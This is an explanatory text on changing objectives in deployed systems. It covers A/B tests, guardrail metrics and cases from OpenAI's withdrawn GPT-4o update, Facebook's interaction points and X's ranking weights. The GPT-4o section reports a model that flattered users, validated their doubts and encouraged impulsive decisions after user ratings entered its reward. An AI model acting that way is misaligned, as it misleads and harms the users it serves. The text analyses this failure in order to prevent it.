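Waiting for two low scores takes 50 extra steps here but makes a false alarm less likely. The team can safely wait if it has saved the earlier checkpoints. If it wants to train further, it should change the objective and restart from one of those checkpoints, since a policy that has stopped producing good solutions may not recover. Each time the team uses the held-out measure to redesign the objective, the new design becomes partly fitted to that measure, so the final test needs one the team hasn't used for those decisions.

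## Changing the mix of signals in a deployed product

A team with a deployed product usually adds a component to the objective or changes a weight rather than writing a new objective. Suppose the mathematics model is now used in a tutoring service, and the team wants to add students' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores for correctness, format and brevity. The ratings might reward clear explanations, which none of the other components measures, but they might also reward the model for praising a student's wrong answer.

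Teams usually test such a change in two stages. In *offline evaluation*, they run the new model on fixed sets of prompts before anyone uses it. In an *A/B test*, they randomly assign users to the old or the new version and compare the two groups. They track the metric they hope to raise, such as the share of students who return the next day, and *guardrail metrics*, which must not fall by more than a set margin. For the tutor, the guardrails could be the rate of right answers and the share of students who finish the course.

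Offline evaluation finds only the faults somebody has written a test for. It also uses fixed prompts, so it can't show how weeks of praise affect a student.

An A/B test gives stronger evidence, because random assignment means that any difference beyond chance comes from the change. But it can still miss a decline. For example, if 80% of answers are right and each group has 10,000 students who ask one question each, the difference between the groups has a standard error of 0.57 percentage points, so the test will usually miss a real fall of half a point. Detecting that fall 80% of the time takes about 100,000 students per group.

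Small losses also add up. If the guardrail allows each change to lower accuracy by up to half a point, and the team releases ten changes that each lower it by 0.4 points, accuracy drops by four points even though every change stayed within the margin. Keeping a small group of students on the original version for several months would reveal the total loss, as well as harms that take too long to appear in a two-week test.

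An A/B test also misses effects that appear only when everyone has the new version. On a social network, for example, authors write what the ranking promotes. If a new ranking reaches only 1% of their readers, they have little reason to write differently, so the test measures how the new ranking performs on posts written for the old one.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI noticed the problem over the weekend and changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night. On 28 April it began restoring the earlier version, and the rollback took about a day.

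OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), describes training on several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data, among other things.

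OpenAI's account of the cause is an inference. The company says that each change looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have tipped the model towards sycophancy. It believes the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably made the shift worse because they can favour agreeable answers. Neither post gives the weights or reports a version trained without the new signal.

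A small invented example shows why the explanation is plausible. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.5 below an honest one, and three new signals each score it 0.2 higher. If the team adds only one new signal, the honest answer still leads by 0.3, but if it adds all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.1 and training starts to reinforce flattery. OpenAI names only one new reward signal, though, so the GPT-4o case may have been more complicated. To find the cause, a team could retrain the full update with one change removed at a time, which requires training one extra model per change.

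OpenAI tested the changes in combination, but this was not enough. Offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it.

OpenAI says its A/B tests use measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The thumbs ratings were therefore part of both the new training signal and the usual test of the result. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model does better on both, so the test was not an independent check.

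The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try certain models early, and announce even subtle updates. In its first post, the company said it was revising its use of feedback to favour long-term satisfaction. OpenAI did not say in either post what weight, if any, the thumbs ratings kept.

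### Facebook's points for interaction

OpenAI reversed its change within days, but Facebook kept a new ranking objective for years and corrected it piece by piece. Metz reported for CNN Business that in late 2017 users were commenting, liking and resharing less. Facebook responded with a metric called *meaningful social interactions*, or MSI, and began ranking posts by it in early 2018. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, published the points MSI assigned to each type of interaction.

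| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the aim was to strengthen relationships and improve well-being. The documents show that Facebook also wanted to stop the decline in engagement.

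The reported points do not depend on whether an interaction is friendly. A post with 100 likes earns 100 points, while one with 10 likes, 10 angry reactions and 5 long, furious comments earns 210, before any multipliers.

The change worked by Facebook's own measures. In tests from August 2018, people spent less time on the site, as Facebook had predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. However, in repeated surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had fallen. Facebook's researchers also found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

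People who wrote posts also adapted to the new ranking. One Polish party's social media team told Facebook that it had raised its share of negative posts from half to 80% because of the change. A test on a small share of users would miss this kind of effect. But the figure is the team's own estimate, and parties and publishers had an interest in changing a ranking that reduced their reach.

In April 2019, a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting posts that had spread through long chains of reshares. The company later identified a related part of the formula, which promoted a post if people further down the chain were likely to share or comment on it. In early tests, reducing this part for civic and health content made false content spread less, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Zuckerberg was open to testing a broader version, but according to an internal memo by Anna Stepanov,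 who led the team proposing it, Facebook would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

Using MSI as a guardrail metric therefore hindered corrections to MSI itself. A correction that removes angry comments will usually lower a score that counts comments, so a team that requires the score to hold steady will reject the correction even when it works as intended. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

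Facebook also changed the weight on emoji reactions. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, Washington Post, 2021) reported that an angry reaction had counted five times as much as a like. According to Nieman Lab (2021), staff working on the quality of the platform had raised concerns about amplifying anger, and managers had responded inconsistently. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* describes internal research that found posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. Reducing the weight on angry reactions limited the spread of these posts, and Facebook eventually cut the weight to zero.

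Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the Post's story made it seem as if Facebook had singled out anger, when it had given all five new reactions the same weight. The objection is fair, and it makes the case more useful to designers, because the equal weights rewarded anger without anyone intending it.

Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president of engineering, told the Journal that people find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had a team to find and reduce such problems. A spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that a ranking change had caused the world's divisions and said that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. The internal documents do not contradict him, because they are about what spread on Facebook. Facebook's tests of individual changes are better evidence about the formula than the complaints are, but the news reports don't describe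 how the tests were designed or how large the effects were.

### Twitter's published weights

Twitter, now called X, published the weights of its ranking formula in 2023. For each post, a model predicted how likely the user was to take each of ten actions. The score was a weighted sum of these probabilities.

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Retweet | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 |
| Reply that the post's author then engages with | 75 |
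| Click on a profile | 12 |
| Worthwhile click on the post (two versions) | 11 and 10 |
| Watching at least half of a video | 0.005 |
| Negative feedback | −74 |
| Report | −369 |

The weights from the fourth row down come from Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. The first three follow from ratios given by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, and in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026). CSMaP equates a reply with 27 retweets, but a reply is worth 27 likes, or 13.5 retweets, under these weights.

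At these weights, a one-point rise in the chance of a reply makes up for a 27-point fall in the chance of a like. A post's rank also depends on the predictions, so it can't be worked out from the weights alone. The Knight First Amendment Institute argues that the training data, which Twitter did not release, matter much more than the code.

A team can change these weights without retraining the model that makes the predictions, so an A/B test can isolate the effect of one weight. For a language model, the team has to train again with the new weight, and two training runs can also differ by chance.

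### What users said about the ranking

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, audited Twitter's ranking from outside the company in February 2023. They recruited 806 users in the United States. For each user, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Participants rated all the posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

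The table shows how the ranked posts differed from the recent ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political posts only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such posts | +0.06 |
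| Wanting to see such posts, political posts only | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the ranked feed's posts overall but liked its political posts less than the recent ones. Milli and colleagues note that in earlier randomised experiments at Twitter, the ranked feed increased the time people spent on the site. A team that judged the ranking by time spent would therefore have approved it without learning that users liked its political posts less.

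Because each participant rated both sets, differences between people cannot explain the results. But the audit compares Twitter's whole ranking system with a simple list of recent posts, so it does not show how much of the effect comes from the weights. It also measures only reactions to single posts. Milli and colleagues cite a study of Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking on users' hostility towards the other political side over up to three months.

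Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by what users said they wanted. For each user, they took the roughly 20 posts the user had already rated, scored them 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer posts from the other political side. It also contained less hostility towards the user's own side, but about as much towards the other side. When they broke ties in favour of less hostile posts instead of at random, the feed became less hostile without showing more posts from the user's own side.

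Nobody used the simulated feed, and about half of the posts available to it came from the ranking it was meant to replace. The study shows which of 20 posts people would choose, but not how they or the posts' writers would behave if a platform ranked by such answers. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

To use stated preferences, a platform can ask a sample of users about individual posts, train a model to predict the answers, and add the prediction to the weighted sum. According to Milli and colleagues, 18 experts from seven platforms agreed at a workshop that many platforms already do this and that it can improve user retention. But survey answers are much rarer than clicks, so they are harder to predict, and engagement still dominates the rankings.

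The study by Epstein and colleagues gives some evidence about which component causes the mismatch. In September and October 2024, they compared the personal values of 715 American users of X with the values expressed in their feeds. Users' values correlated at 0.30 with those in posts from the accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values the ranking amplified. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

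Likes and reposts matched users' values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies hardly did (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), possibly because people often reply to argue, though Epstein and colleagues say that this explanation still needs a causal test. If it is right, training on a formula that counts a reply as 27 likes would teach the system to show people what they disagree with. The evidence on replies is also thin, since the engagement data contain 961 actions by 149 people, of which only about 65 (6.8%) were replies.

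### Changing the weight on replies

X has since changed that weight. In August 2026 it released new ranking code with the current weights, but Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that it withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walk-through of the code, describes a weighted sum of about 60 predictions, in which a like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying a link 20 and a report −234. Antipov (2026) also reports, in the Russian news article *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, that copying a link has 40 times the weight of a like.

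These weights reflect how rare each action is as well as how much it is valued. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, comments in the code explain that rare actions need larger weights to have any noticeable effect on the score. It adds that the formula uses the chance that a particular viewer will report the post, not the number of past reports, so some readers were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes.

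X also adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts when the author and viewer follow each other. It multiplies the total by 0.75 for posts from accounts the viewer does not follow. The next table applies both sets of weights to two invented posts. A friend's photo has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply. A stranger's provocative post has a 2% chance of a like, a 3% chance of a reply and a 0.02% chance of a report.

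| Post | 2023 weights | 2026 weights alone | 2026 weights with bonus and discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's photo | 0.118 | 0.075 | 0.150 |
| Stranger's provocative post | 0.341 | 0.113 | 0.085 |

The smaller reply weight narrows the gap, but the provocative post still ranks first until the friend's photo gets the bonus. The bonus depends on who wrote the post, not on the tone of the expected replies, so it also raises provocative posts by friends.

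Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that predicting replies had been the largest cause of *ragebait*, posts written to provoke anger. 404 Media (2026) reported his claim that a "15x boost" for friends' posts had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The published code raises the weight fourfold, from 5 to 20, and Bier neither gave data nor defined ragebait.

X could test the claim by giving the bonus to a random half of users while keeping everything else the same. It could then compare how many angry replies each half writes and ask both halves whether they want more posts like those in their feeds. To learn whether authors also write less ragebait, it would have to switch the bonus on for whole communities or countries at a time, because authors respond to what most of their readers see.
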